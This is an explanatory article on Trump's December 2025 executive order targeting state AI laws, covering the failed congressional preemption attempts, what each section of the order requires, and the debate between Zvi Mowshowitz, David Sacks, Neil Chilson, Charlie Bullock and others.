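# Zvi Mowshowitz's objection to Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws

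## What does the order do, and what led to it?

On 11 December 2025 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14365, "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence". It directs federal agencies to sue states, withhold money from them and otherwise press them over AI laws that his administration considers too burdensome. Zvi Mowshowitz, a former professional gambler and equities trader (*Bet on it*, Complex Systems podcast) who writes the AI newsletter *Don't Worry About the Vase*, criticized the order. In *AI 147 Flash Forward* (2025) he objected that the administration wanted to remove state rules without offering federal rules to replace them. He expected the order to do mostly nothing, but thought it would be quite bad if the threats to cut off money worked.

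An executive order is an instruction from the president to executive branch officials and agencies. It can announce goals and tell them how to use powers they already hold, but it is not a statute and cannot repeal a state law. Only valid federal law can displace state law, because the Constitution ranks federal law higher. This is called preemption. Congress can preempt state law by passing a statute, and an agency can do so by regulation if Congress has expressly or implicitly given it that authority. *Legal Issues Raised by the Proposed Executive Order on AI Preemption* (Bullock, 2025), a commentary on an earlier draft of the order, explained that a president acting alone generally cannot preempt state law, and the draft did not claim otherwise. So a state law that the administration dislikes stays in force until a court strikes it down, Congress or an authorised agency overrides it, or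 the state gives way.

Congress was therefore the obvious place to go, and supporters of preemption had gone there twice in 2025.

### Two failures in Congress

The first attempt was a moratorium, a ban on state AI regulation for a fixed number of years, which Senate Republicans placed in that summer's budget bill. They chose that bill because it moved under reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget measures by simple majority when most legislation needs 60 votes. The Senate Commerce Committee released the moratorium's text on 5 June 2025. The ban would have lasted ten years and, as Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* reported, involved $500 million of new money for the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), which pays states to extend high-speed internet. According to Bullock, the final drafts put a state's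 BEAD funding at risk only if the state chose to take a share of the new $500 million. The moratorium was also one of several preemption proposals with an exception for "generally applicable" laws, and experts hardly agree on what that phrase means, according to LawAI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws*.

Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, objected that the moratorium would undermine state laws on children's online safety and consumer privacy. She and Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, agreed on a compromise that shortened the moratorium from ten years to five and exempted certain state laws. Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now* recounted that the deal collapsed during the Senate's long run of amendment votes. Blackburn then joined Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, in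 an amendment to remove the moratorium. The Senate adopted it 99-1, according to the committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*.

The 99-1 vote, held in the early hours of 1 July, probably overstates the opposition. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted no, so even Cruz voted to remove the text his committee had written. Outside the Senate, Microsoft and Meta had made the provision their top priority, and two White House technology advisers, David Sacks and Michael Kratsios, supported it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025). Both men have duties under the order that Trump signed five months later.

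The second attempt, in November, was through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill that Congress treats as must-pass. Sacks and Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, led the drive, according to people familiar with the talks cited in Bloomberg Government's *Trump Seeks to Halt State AI Rules Vilified by Tech Industry* (2025). The AI policy newsletter Transformer recounts the week in *Preemption isn’t looking any better second time round*. Scalise floated the plan on Monday 17 November, and Trump endorsed it on Tuesday, calling for a "Federal Standard". On Wednesday Transformer published a leaked draft of an executive order, "Eliminating State Law Obstruction of National AI Policy". Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, immediately began using the draft to threaten Congress. By Thursday House Republican leaders had reportedly asked the White House to hold the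 order back while they negotiated. Mowshowitz wrote in *AI 143 Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2025) that the week looked like an all-out White House attack to force through a full moratorium.

The votes were harder to find than in the summer. A defense bill needs 60 votes in the Senate, so it needed some Democratic support, and Senate Democrats were opposed. Mike Rogers, the Republican chair of the House Armed Services Committee, and the Republican governors Ron DeSantis, Spencer Cox and Sarah Huckabee Sanders were also opposed. On 2 December Scalise told reporters that the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for the provision, which Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025) presented as a sign of defeat. The House Armed Services Committee released the compromise text on 7 December without preemption, MeriTalk reported.

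Trump announced the order the next morning. He complained in a post that no company could be expected to seek "50 Approvals" for each new step (Bloomberg Government, *Trump Says He’ll Sign Executive Order Curbing State AI Rules*, 2025) and called for "One Rulebook" (MLex, *Trump says 'one rule' AI order targeting states is imminent*, 2025). Three days later he signed the order in the Oval Office, with Cruz, Lutnick and Sacks beside him, and said developers needed "a central source of approval" (Hendrix, *Trump Signs Executive Order To Combat State AI Regulation*, 2025). The order does not create a rulebook or an office to grant approvals.

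### What each section requires

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), has nine sections. Sections 3 to 8 contain its instructions, and most of the deadlines run from the day of signing.

| Section | Who must act | Task | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Attorney General | Set up the AI Litigation Task Force | 30 days (10 January 2026) |
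| 4 | Secretary of Commerce | Publish an evaluation of state AI laws | 90 days (11 March 2026) |
| 5(a) | Secretary of Commerce | Issue a notice of conditions on BEAD money | 90 days (11 March 2026) |
| 5(b) | All executive departments and agencies | Assess whether they can attach conditions to discretionary grants | None |
| 6 | Chairman of the Federal Communications Commission | Open a proceeding on a federal disclosure standard | 90 days after Commerce publishes its list of onerous laws |
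| 7 | Chairman of the Federal Trade Commission | Issue a policy statement on deception and AI models | 90 days (11 March 2026) |
| 8 | Special Advisor for AI and Crypto; Assistant to the President for Science and Technology | Prepare a recommendation for legislation | None |

In section 1, Trump argues that fifty sets of state rules make compliance difficult, especially for start-ups, that state laws increasingly require companies to build ideological bias into their models, and that some state laws reach beyond the state's own borders. His example of bias is the Colorado AI Act, the only state law the order names. The act requires companies that build or use AI for important decisions about people, such as hiring or lending, to guard against algorithmic discrimination. Trump argues that a company trying to avoid a "differential treatment or impact" on protected groups might have to make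 its model give false answers. Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat who signed the act in 2024, has since criticised it and, as Bullock notes, backed broad federal preemption to get rid of it.

Section 1 ends by committing the administration to work with Congress on a national standard and, until one exists, to check "the most onerous and excessive" state laws. Section 2 states the policy in one sentence: to sustain American dominance in AI "through a minimally burdensome national policy framework for AI". The sentence is vague, but it matters because later sections require officials to measure state laws against it.

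Under section 3, the sole job of the Justice Department's new task force is to challenge state AI laws inconsistent with the policy in section 2. The order suggests arguing that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce or that existing federal regulations preempt it. The first argument relies on the dormant Commerce Clause, which limits how far states may burden trade across state lines even where Congress has not acted. The Attorney General may also challenge any state AI law that is "otherwise unlawful" in the Attorney General's judgment. Inconsistency with section 2 gives the task force a reason to challenge a law, but to win, the government's lawyers must show that the law violates some other legal rule.

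Section 4 requires the Commerce Department to publish an evaluation that identifies "onerous" state laws that conflict with the order's policy, as well as laws to refer to the task force. At a minimum, it must identify laws that require AI models to alter truthful outputs and laws that may compel developers or deployers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment or another part of the Constitution. Commerce may also name state laws that it thinks promote innovation. The evaluation itself imposes no penalty, but much of the rest of the order depends on it.

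Section 5 of the order concerns funding from BEAD, a $42.45 billion program that Congress created in 2021. In June 2023 the government allocated a share to each of 56 states and territories, some of which planned to spend part of it on things other than building networks. In June 2025 the administration restructured the program and withdrew its approval for all such "non-deployment" spending, which Bullock estimates at more than $21 billion in total. Section 5(a) makes states with onerous AI laws ineligible for these non-deployment funds, "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". It does not affect the money for building networks. The notice has to exclude the states on Commerce's list, but both documents are due on the same day.

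Section 5(b) is much broader, but it only requires every federal agency to consider whether it can make its discretionary grants conditional on a state not enacting an AI law that conflicts with the policy. A state that already has such a law would have to sign a binding agreement not to enforce it while the grant runs. The federal government gives state and local governments about a trillion dollars a year, and more than a quarter of that is discretionary, so the conditions could affect a very large sum. Bullock thought section 5 had the most potential of any part of the draft to affect state legislation, because the threat of losing funding might deter some states whatever a court eventually decided.

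Sections 6 and 7 concern two commissions that regulate business. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which oversees telephone, broadcast and internet services, must open a proceeding on whether to adopt a reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. The commentary *Raising the Cost of Bad AI Laws* identifies this step as a Notice of Inquiry, which an agency sometimes issues before deciding whether to begin making a rule. The FCC's deadline is counted from the day Commerce publishes its list, so the FCC would have no deadline if Commerce published nothing. If Commerce took its full 90 days, the deadline would be 9 June 2026.

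The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a federal statute against unfair and deceptive business practices. The order requires its chairman to issue a policy statement explaining when that statute preempts state laws that require changes to a model's truthful outputs. The reasoning is roughly that a model deceives customers when it replaces a true answer with an altered one, and a state cannot require deception that federal law forbids. A policy statement generally cannot preempt state law by itself, but government lawyers and companies could cite it in court.

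Only Section 8 is about legislation. It requires Sacks, the Special Advisor for AI and Crypto, and Kratsios, the president's science and technology assistant, to draft a recommendation to Congress for a uniform federal framework that preempts conflicting state laws. The recommendation may not propose preempting otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, on computing and data center infrastructure (except for general permitting reforms), or on a state government's own purchase and use of AI. The list of exemptions ends with "other topics as shall be determined". These exemptions apply only to the recommendation, not to the task force, the Commerce list or the grant conditions, and people disputed how much they matter as soon as the order appeared.

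Sections 3, 4 and 5 are aimed at the states and direct federal officials to sue them, list their laws and reconsider their grants. Sections 6 and 7 ask two commissions to prepare federal positions that might later override state law. A federal framework appears only as a possible outcome of the FCC's inquiry and as a proposal that Congress can ignore.

### How the final text differs from the draft

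Most of these provisions were already in the draft that leaked on 19 November. The tone changed most. The draft's opening section attacked California for a "complex and burdensome" disclosure law resting on a "purely speculative" suspicion of catastrophic risk. California had enacted that law, SB 53, in September 2025. It requires developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, to publish safety information, and it protects whistleblowers. The final order doesn't mention SB 53, as Transformer's *We're in the dumbest timeline* pointed out the day after the signing. It also omits a passage blaming such laws on "sophisticated proponents of a fear-based regulatory capture strategy", meaning people who stoke fear of AI to win rules that favour themselves. The draft's title survives only in the web address of the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework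 for Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

Other edits narrowed the instructions a little. The draft's policy was a "minimally burdensome, uniform" national framework. Section 2 of the final order drops "uniform", but section 8 keeps it. The task force must now challenge only state AI laws that are inconsistent with the policy, rather than state AI laws in general. Commerce now has to look for conflicting laws that are "onerous", not all conflicting laws. A state that promises not to enforce its law in return for a grant is now bound for the grant's performance period, instead of any year in which it receives the money.

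The largest addition is in section 8, which exempts state laws on child safety, data centers and procurement from the proposed preemptive framework. The draft asked for such a framework but listed no exemptions. Section 1 also has a new sentence stating that a national framework should protect children, prevent censorship, respect copyrights and safeguard communities.

The final order's softer wording drops California's SB 53 from the preamble, but sections 4 and 6 could still apply to it. Section 4 still directs Commerce to look for laws that unconstitutionally compel disclosure, and section 6 is nearly unchanged from the draft. Bullock, reading the draft, presumed that the "conflicting State laws" in section 6 were transparency laws such as SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, a similar measure for frontier models.

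## Why did supporters want state AI laws set aside, and how were they answered?

David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, argued for the order on X three days before Trump signed it. MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative site that campaigns against online censorship, quoted much of the post. Sacks said that AI is an interstate business, that states were already giving it contradictory rules, that some of those rules were "ideological meddling", and that the United States could not win the AI race with "a confusing patchwork of regulation". Think tanks and business lobbyists developed each of these arguments, and critics answered some better than others.

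### The cost of fifty rulebooks

A company that sells an AI hiring tool online usually has customers in many states. Where the rules differ, it can build a separate version for each state or follow the strictest rule everywhere. Either way, it has to work out what every law requires, and a start-up has far fewer customers than Google to spread that cost over. According to a news report on the trading platform Webull, Sacks warned of "50 different AI models for 50 different states" and a regulatory morass worse than Europe's. Some Democrats shared the worry. *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”* quotes Colorado's Governor Polis as warning that a state patchwork could "deter competition in an open market".

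The figures supporters usually cited were counts of bills. Crenshaw, writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, counted more than 1,100 in 2025. These counts exaggerate the burden, because nobody has to comply with a bill that fails. In *Targeting State AI Laws Undermines, Rather than Advances, U.S. Technology Leadership*, Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, wrote that more than 100 were signed into law that year. That is still many laws, and Mehta agreed that differing state privacy laws already burden small businesses most.

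Crenshaw also cited a projection by the Common Sense Institute that the Colorado AI Act would cost the state 40,000 jobs and $7 billion in output. Colorado replaced the act in May 2026, before it took effect, as DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explained, so the projection can't be checked against experience. Under the original text, the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections in Interactions with Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024), a business with fewer than fifty employees could skip the risk-management program and the annual impact assessment if it used someone else's AI system, did not train it on its own data, and met a few other conditions. Small developers had no such exemption, so an AI start-up would have had to comply in full. The replacement law doesn't exempt small businesses that use AI, according to the law firm Alston & Bird.

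Critics replied that differing state laws are ordinary, and even useful. Sanders and Schneier (2025) pointed out in *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* that makers of cars, toys, food and drugs all cope with local regulation, and that AI companies have complied with European rules much stricter than any American state's. They wanted states to try different approaches so that Congress could learn from the results. Their examples fit large companies better than start-ups, which can put off entering Europe but can hardly avoid California.

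Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute and a former Federal Trade Commission official, had a sharper answer to the idea of states as laboratories. "Once the fumes escape the hood, it's no longer an experiment," he told Nicastro (2025), in *Strangling AI, One State at a Time*. California is the usual example of a state whose rules reach beyond its borders, because a company that needs Californian customers may apply California's rules to everyone. R Street Institute's *Trump AI Executive Order Targets State Regulatory Overreach To Protect National Markets* calls this the "Sacramento effect". It is a real problem, but it conflicts with Sacks's warning about fifty different models. If every company follows the strictest state, the industry has one rulebook in practice, and the complaint is that Californians wrote it. Texans have no vote in California's legislature, so the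 complaint has some force, but it has little to do with the work of reading fifty laws.

Even people who accepted that a patchwork is costly doubted that the order would help. Companies still had to obey every state law, and they also had to guess which ones the Justice Department would challenge. A briefing from the law firm Fenwick, *White House Executive Order Creates National AI Policy, Overriding States*, advised them to prepare for legal uncertainty. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump’s Executive Order on AI Creates a Dangerous Regulatory Vacuum* (2025) argued that this "legal limbo" favors companies with large legal teams, which would hurt the start-ups the order was supposed to help. Shakeel Hashim of Transformer expected California and New York to ignore the order while the courts considered it.

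In *Raising the Cost of Bad AI Laws*, Chilson wrote that lawsuits cost a state money even when it wins, so the task force could have a chilling effect on AI legislation. "That's the point," he added. He thought states would finally have a reason to think twice about vague and unworkable rules. Adam Billen of Encode, a nonprofit that works on child safety and AI threats, predicted the same effect in Michigan Public's *Trump is trying to preempt state AI laws via an executive order* (2025), but he thought it would make states afraid to protect their residents.

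### The lead over China

The White House describes AI in the order as a "race with adversaries for supremacy". At the signing, Trump said China is "unified" because President Xi alone decides, and that the United States had to be unified too. Supporters argue that American companies will invest less and release products later if they must satisfy fifty governments while their Chinese competitors have to satisfy only one.

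R Street Institute pointed to the 1990s, when Congress and the Clinton administration chose light and mostly national rules for the internet over separate state regimes, and American companies went on to lead the world in digital technology. The example is suggestive, but R Street did not separate the effect of light rules from the effect of national ones, so it is hard to know how much of the success came from having a single set of rules.

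Mehta replied for CSIS that the order would weaken the American position. He found little evidence that state laws had slowed AI development much, and described the administration's concerns as "largely a matter of false urgency". He also argued that leadership depends on people using the technology as well as on companies building it. In a Gallup survey he cited, 80 percent of American adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed, and 9 percent wanted to develop AI as quickly as possible. He thought that attacking state laws before federal ones exist would deepen public distrust and slow adoption, while China was investing heavily in adoption. It would also make it harder to persuade other countries to harmonize their rules, because the United States would have no law of its own to offer them.

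The adoption argument is incomplete because the poll shows that Americans want rules, but not that they would use AI less if their states had fewer. Mehta's request for evidence of harm is stronger, since supporters were the ones demanding immediate action and they offered mostly bill counts and forecasts.

Trump also undercut his own argument the week he signed the order, when he allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips, among its most powerful, to approved customers in China. Michael Sobolik, who studies competition with China at the Hudson Institute, told Michigan Public that large sales could dilute the "most significant advantage" America has in the race. State laws might still slow American companies down, but it's hard to believe that the race with China determined every White House decision on AI policy.

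### Ideological bias and the Colorado law

Sacks complained that California, Colorado and Illinois were trying to punish "algorithmic discrimination". He compared this to the thinking behind "black George Washington", referring to pictures Google's Gemini had produced of historical figures with invented ethnicities. Trump made the same kind of complaint in the order, charging that the Colorado AI Act might force models to give false answers.

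A serious argument supports this. Suppose a lender uses an AI model to predict who will repay a loan, and its accurate predictions favor one ethnic group over another. If the law holds the lender responsible for unequal results, and not only for unequal treatment, the lender has a reason to adjust the predictions until the results are equal, which would make the predictions less accurate.

The statute gives this reading some support. It defined algorithmic discrimination as any condition in which an AI system's use "results in an unlawful differential treatment or impact" that disfavors people on protected grounds such as race, sex or age. The word "impact" covers outcomes that nobody intended. But the quotation in Trump's order begins just after the word "unlawful", which seems to limit the definition to treatment or impact that some other law already forbids. If so, the lender would have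 faced much the same pressure without Colorado's act.

The act did not require companies to make their models give false answers. Developers and users of AI had to take "reasonable care" against known or foreseeable risks of discrimination, and were presumed to have done so if they met the act's requirements on documentation, testing and notice. When an AI system contributed to a decision against someone, the company had to give its reasons, let the person correct wrong data and offer an appeal. The act also stated that it imposed no obligation that would infringe freedom of speech.

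These duties covered only AI used for important decisions about people, so they did not apply to a chatbot that only answers questions or to an image generator like Gemini's. Google's odd pictures appeared in February 2024, three months before Polis signed the act, so the act cannot have caused them. Supporters could have found better evidence of an ideological leaning in one of the act's exceptions, which allowed but did not require companies to use AI to widen a pool of applicants "to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination".

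Trump's claim is therefore a plausible guess about how some nervous companies might have behaved, but a poor description of what the law required. Robert Rodriguez, the Democratic majority leader of the Colorado Senate, who sponsored the act, told CBS News that the 2024 version was "pretty aggressive". The replacement, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, removing the only example the order named.

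The bias argument also applies to fewer laws than the order does, since a disclosure law such as California's SB 53 does not require a model to give particular answers. The America First Policy Institute, which supports Trump, wanted a federal framework to distinguish child safety and transparency rules from "Colorado-style ideological mandates".

### A business that crosses state lines

A developer may design a model in one state, train it in a second and run it in a third for customers everywhere. Sacks called this "clearly interstate commerce", which the Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the order "a positive step" because many AI debates are "more appropriately addressed at the federal level", but it had reservations, including that the next president could revoke the order. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar, wrote in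 the Washington Examiner that states may experiment as long as the effects fall on their own residents, and that AI's national scope makes this difficult.

Sacks described the industry accurately, but his description shows only that Congress may regulate AI, not that states must stay out until it does. John Bergmayer of Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, told Michigan Public that states regulate interstate commerce "all the time", and cited a 2023 Supreme Court decision that upheld California's rules for pork even though they affected farmers in other states.

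Congress had twice declined to block state AI laws and had passed no general AI law. The law firm Goodwin (2025) observed that this had in effect left the states in charge. Butler (2025), in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist*, saw little sign that Washington agreed on what a federal law should look like. The interstate argument is a good reason for Congress to legislate, but a much weaker one for a president to act without Congress. Several supporters came close to accepting this. The Center for Data Innovation, in *The White House AI Order Sends the Right Message* (2025), defended the order as a way to "catalyze" action by Congress, which the order could not replace.

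### Republicans against the order

Some of the fiercest opposition came from other Republicans. Ron DeSantis, the governor of Florida, wanted to pass an "AI Bill of Rights" with parental controls, privacy protections and limits on using a person's name or likeness. He objected to Congress blocking the states without a "coherent regulatory scheme", according to Axios' *States defiant in face of Trump's AI executive order* (2025), and held that an executive order could not preempt state law. After Trump signed the order, DeSantis maintained that Florida had "a right" to regulate AI, according to The Capitolist's *Florida can regulate AI despite Trump’s order, DeSantis says*. Sacks had tried to win over such critics by arguing that Republican states could do little about biased AI while California had the most market power, and that states would keep their child safety laws under a federal framework.

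Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser who hosts the *War Room* podcast, was angrier about the technology industry. In Axios' *Trump signs executive order targeting state AI laws* (2025), he accused Sacks of misleading the president after failing twice to get "AI Amnesty" through Congress. According to MEAWW's *Trump AI executive order exposes growing Republican rift over state regulation*, he also called the order "entirely unenforceable" and accused "tech bros" of enriching themselves while driving away Trump's base. Joe Allen, the AI expert on Bannon's show, warned in Axios' *MAGA scrambles to influence Trump's AI executive order* (2025) that Republicans would "get wrecked" if they handed the future to technology executives.

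Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri had attacked the attempt to put preemption in the defense bill as "a terrible provision". The Washington Examiner listed him among the populists who warned that short-term benefits for American industry would not outweigh the drawbacks. Many other Republicans worried about intellectual property, jobs and children, and disliked the president bypassing Congress, but avoided criticizing him directly, according to a report in The Hill quoted by Raw Story.

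Jipping and Malcolm, conservative lawyers at the Heritage Foundation, agreed with Trump about the patchwork of state laws in *Trump’s Executive Order on AI Might Be a Bridge Too Far* and thought a national framework "possible, even laudable". But they feared that officials could define "onerous" so broadly that states lost powers the Constitution reserves to them, such as protecting children from pornography. Some conservatives also feared that a future Democratic administration would use a single federal standard against them.

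Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026) reports that fifty Republican state lawmakers wrote to Trump in March 2026 that they were "deeply concerned" about officials pressing legislators in Utah.

### One national rule, and when

Much of this debate conflated two questions. One was whether a single national rule would be better than fifty state ones, and people disagreed about that less than it seemed. Mehta considered preemption "a worthwhile goal", the NYU center accepted that a patchwork causes problems, and DeSantis complained that Congress had no scheme to offer. Sanders and Schneier were more attached to state experiments, but they too expected those experiments to lead to a better federal policy.

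The advantages of uniform rules do not settle whether state laws should be set aside before a national law exists. Striking down one state's law does not give the other forty-nine a common standard. Supporters therefore needed to show that state laws were doing serious harm in the meantime, or that Congress would act only under pressure. Chilson defended the order on both grounds, as a check on the worst laws and "a bridge to legislation". Mehta thought it put "the cart before the horse" and advised the administration to delay it and work on a bill. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism* recounts that, during the earlier fight over the moratorium, one lawmaker insisted on federal privacy and child safety laws before any block on the states.

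Congress can preempt state laws without writing a new set of federal rules. LawAI gives the example of the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, in which Congress stopped states from regulating airlines' rates, routes and services while cutting federal regulation of the same things. But Congress made that choice itself, for a limited list of subjects, and no such decision supported the order. Marcus, in *A sad day for America*, exaggerated when he wrote that the order left AI essentially unregulated, because the state laws remained in force. But if the order removed or deterred a state law, people would have to wait for Congress to replace it, and Congress had already spent more than twenty years working on a comprehensive privacy law.

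## What did Mowshowitz object to, and how did defenders reply?

Mowshowitz did not believe that federal rules would follow. Sacks had promoted the order as "One Rulebook", and shortly before the signing Mowshowitz asked what was in the rulebook and answered, "A blank sheet of paper." If the order worked, the state AI laws would be gone, and companies would be bound only by older laws written without AI in mind.

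### The rulebook and the four Cs

Mowshowitz took his evidence mostly from Sacks. In a post on X defending the coming order, Sacks reassured critics about what he called "the 4 C's", which Webull lists as child safety, communities, creators and censorship. According to MRC Free Speech America, he said that states could still regulate child safety and local AI infrastructure, that copyright would remain a federal matter, and that the federal government could prevent censorship better than the states. He added a fifth C, competitiveness, which was his argument about China.

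These are mostly promises to leave existing protections alone. None would require a company to test a frontier model for dangerous abilities or tell the public how it handles the risks. Mowshowitz concluded that Sacks wanted to get rid of every transparency requirement for frontier developers and would not give AI safety even "lip service".

Sacks confirmed much of this five days after the signing, in an interview with the conservative radio host Hugh Hewitt, *David Sacks, President Trump's Czar On AI* (2025). He was not very worried about AI causing a catastrophe, and thought the comparison with nuclear weapons went too far because AI is mainly a consumer technology. He called SB 53 burdensome on its own, and worse if every state copied it. He leaned towards letting existing agencies handle AI in their own fields, such as the Food and Drug Administration for drug development, though the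 White House had not decided. It is hard to see which agency would then be responsible for a general-purpose model that turned out to be dangerous.

Sacks also told Hewitt that big technology companies could afford to comply with state laws but start-ups would suffer. Mowshowitz dismissed this argument, writing that the safety rules in dispute would not apply to small developers and so would place no burden on them.

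Defenders replied that Mowshowitz was treating a temporary measure as the whole plan. Chilson called the order a stopgap in *Raising the Cost of Bad AI Laws*. Sacks called it "more of a roadmap to the preemption" and said the White House wanted a bill for Trump to sign. Mowshowitz acknowledged that the order mentions a future framework that might contain real rules. He did not expect such a framework, because he took "minimally burdensome" to mean no burden and therefore no rules. He also noticed that Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser, had celebrated the signing without mentioning a framework.

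The record supported this guess about intentions. *Friendly Fire*, a critical essay from the week of the signing, counted three attempts at preemption, including the order, and found no proposed federal standards in any of them. It described the choice as "state standards versus federal nothing". Chilson's reply depended on a bill that was not yet available to read.

One supporter of preemption, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, did publish an offer that month. Its proposed federal framework would let states enforce existing law and regulate some local questions, but otherwise bar them from regulating AI. In return, the federal government would require parental consent for users under 13, measure whether models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and, at most, set a national transparency standard. That standard would cover details such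 as who built a model, when it was released, which languages it supports and its terms of service. Mowshowitz applauded the firm for proposing something tangible, but pointed out that none of those disclosures concerned the dangers that make people want transparency. He summed up the offer as "nothing, except also give us money", because the plan also included money for research, training and computing infrastructure.

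### Ball's bargain

Mowshowitz did not object to all preemption. He praised a proposal by Dean Ball, a former Trump administration official who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, as a serious framework and a possible basis for a deal both sides could accept. Ball's *Be It Enacted* sets out the proposal and includes draft legislative text.

Ball's bill would create two permanent disclosure duties. Developers that spend more than a set amount on AI research would have to publish how they test for and reduce frontier risks, a requirement Ball modelled on a recent California law. Developers of widely used language models would have to publish a model specification, which describes how they intend the model to behave and what constraints or biases they have built into it. They would also have to explain how they identify child users and what they change for those users. Ball used separate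 thresholds because a company may meet only one. Character.AI has many users but probably spends too little on research to meet the first, while Safe Superintelligence spends heavily on research but has no public product.

In exchange, for three years states could not enact laws aimed at AI developers on algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination, disclosure or mental health. They could still regulate how therapists or schools use AI. General laws on consumer protection, civil rights and privacy would continue to apply, as would the common law, the judge-made rules under which people can sue for harm. Ball relied heavily on the common law because AI companies lack the broad protection from lawsuits that internet services have traditionally had.

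Ball conceded that his choice of subjects was imperfect, and that Congress can hardly tell which state laws to displace until it has settled its own policy. But his bill would have given people who worry about frontier models a permanent federal rule in return for a temporary limit on the states. Mowshowitz thought the proposal was great, and complained that none of the policymakers had shown interest in it.

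### Threats and preemption

Mowshowitz called the threat to withhold money "de facto preemption". He accused the order's supporters of presenting it as preemption when they praised it and denying that it was preemption when anyone objected. In a mild example from Hewitt's interview, Hewitt introduced the order as one "preempting the states", and Sacks had to explain that it was not the preemption itself.

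Chilson replied that the order "CREATES NO NEW PREEMPTION", because only Congress can do that. He added that the Justice Department could already sue over unlawful state laws.

Chilson is right about the law, but his answer does not address the grant conditions. If a state signed the non-enforcement agreement in section 5(b), companies there would be as free of its AI law during the grant period as if Congress had overridden it. The state can refuse the money, which is a real difference from preemption, but a small one for a state that badly needs the grant. Mowshowitz therefore called Chilson's point technically true but "highly misleading" in practice. Chilson had described discouraging state laws as the order's purpose, and Mowshowitz did not deny it.

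### Whom the exemptions protect

The same disagreement came up over protections for children. Chilson considered the new exemptions in section 8 the largest substantive change from the leaked draft, and thought they refuted the charge that Trump wanted a total federal takeover. He wrote that anyone who claimed the order threatened state safeguards for children either had not read it or was willfully ignoring the text.

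Charlie Bullock, the LawAI researcher who had analysed the draft, replied that nobody was worried about section 8. That section only calls for a proposal to Congress, and the sections on lawsuits and grants contain no exemption for child safety laws. Chilson then asked which part of the order threatened to preempt a lawful state law protecting children. He argued that only Congress could preempt such a law, so the recommendation to Congress was the only part of the order that could pose that threat.

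Bullock had the better of this exchange. A lawsuit or a lost grant can put pressure on a lawful state statute even if nothing preempts it, but Chilson asked his question as if only preemption could endanger a state law. Mowshowitz agreed with Bullock, and added that Sacks had called new protections unnecessary and that the promised framework was unlikely to be real.

Defenders could also point to an assurance from Sacks, who told Hewitt that the administration would not challenge the states on child safety or on whether a community wants a data center. The assurance had some value because the order directs the task force to consult him. But he also said that the order listed these areas as exempt from challenge, when the list applies only to the recommendation to Congress. A commentary carried by the National Education Policy Center (NEPC) accused him of spreading misinformation on this point,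 particularly to Republican governors.

Within months of the assurance, the White House opposed a Utah bill even though it included a child safety provision. The bill, HB 286, would have required frontier AI companies to publish plans for reducing harms to children and to the public. According to the Institute for Family Studies' *Utah Poll*, the White House sent Republican lawmakers a one-sentence memo that called the bill "unfixable". The institute, a think tank that opposes preemption, concluded that the administration appeared to have broken its promise, though the White House may have objected to the bill's frontier safety provisions instead.

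### A threat that does nothing

Mowshowitz thought the order's real purpose was to save face after two defeats in Congress. His legal sources told him the constitutional challenges to state laws were extremely weak. Similar orders on climate change seemed to have had no effect. He thought only the threat to broadband funding was likely to matter, and he expected courts to rule it illegal because Congress had created the broadband program for purposes other than controlling AI policy. After the signing he wrote that he mostly expected the order "to quietly do nothing".

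Mowshowitz also conceded that the final text improved on the draft, although he compared the softer version to a bully who takes only some of your lunch money. He called Colorado's law "rather terrible" and thought it plausibly unconstitutional in various ways. In his view, the government was welcome to challenge it in court.

Mowshowitz called the order an attempt to bully the states and also predicted that it would do nothing. These claims are consistent, because a threat can fail. He wrote that it would be quite bad if the funding threat turned out to be both legal and effective, but he expected it to be neither.

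A threat can work even if it isn't legal, as Bullock had argued about the leaked draft, because a state that eventually won in court might still wait years for its broadband money. He expected the effect to vary by state. Politicians in Democratic states would have good reason to fight Trump over popular laws, while those in Republican states might prefer to avoid a quarrel with him.

The money is unevenly distributed too. According to *Friendly Fire*, the broadband program gives Alaska $1,387 per resident and West Virginia, Wyoming, Montana and Mississippi more than $400 each, but New York and Massachusetts less than $35. The order puts only part of the program's money at risk, but the states that get the most per resident would feel a cut most. The order could leave California's and New York's laws untouched and still stop a bill in a poorer, more rural state. Mowshowitz's forecast fits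 the laws he cared about most, but he was too quick to extend it to every state.

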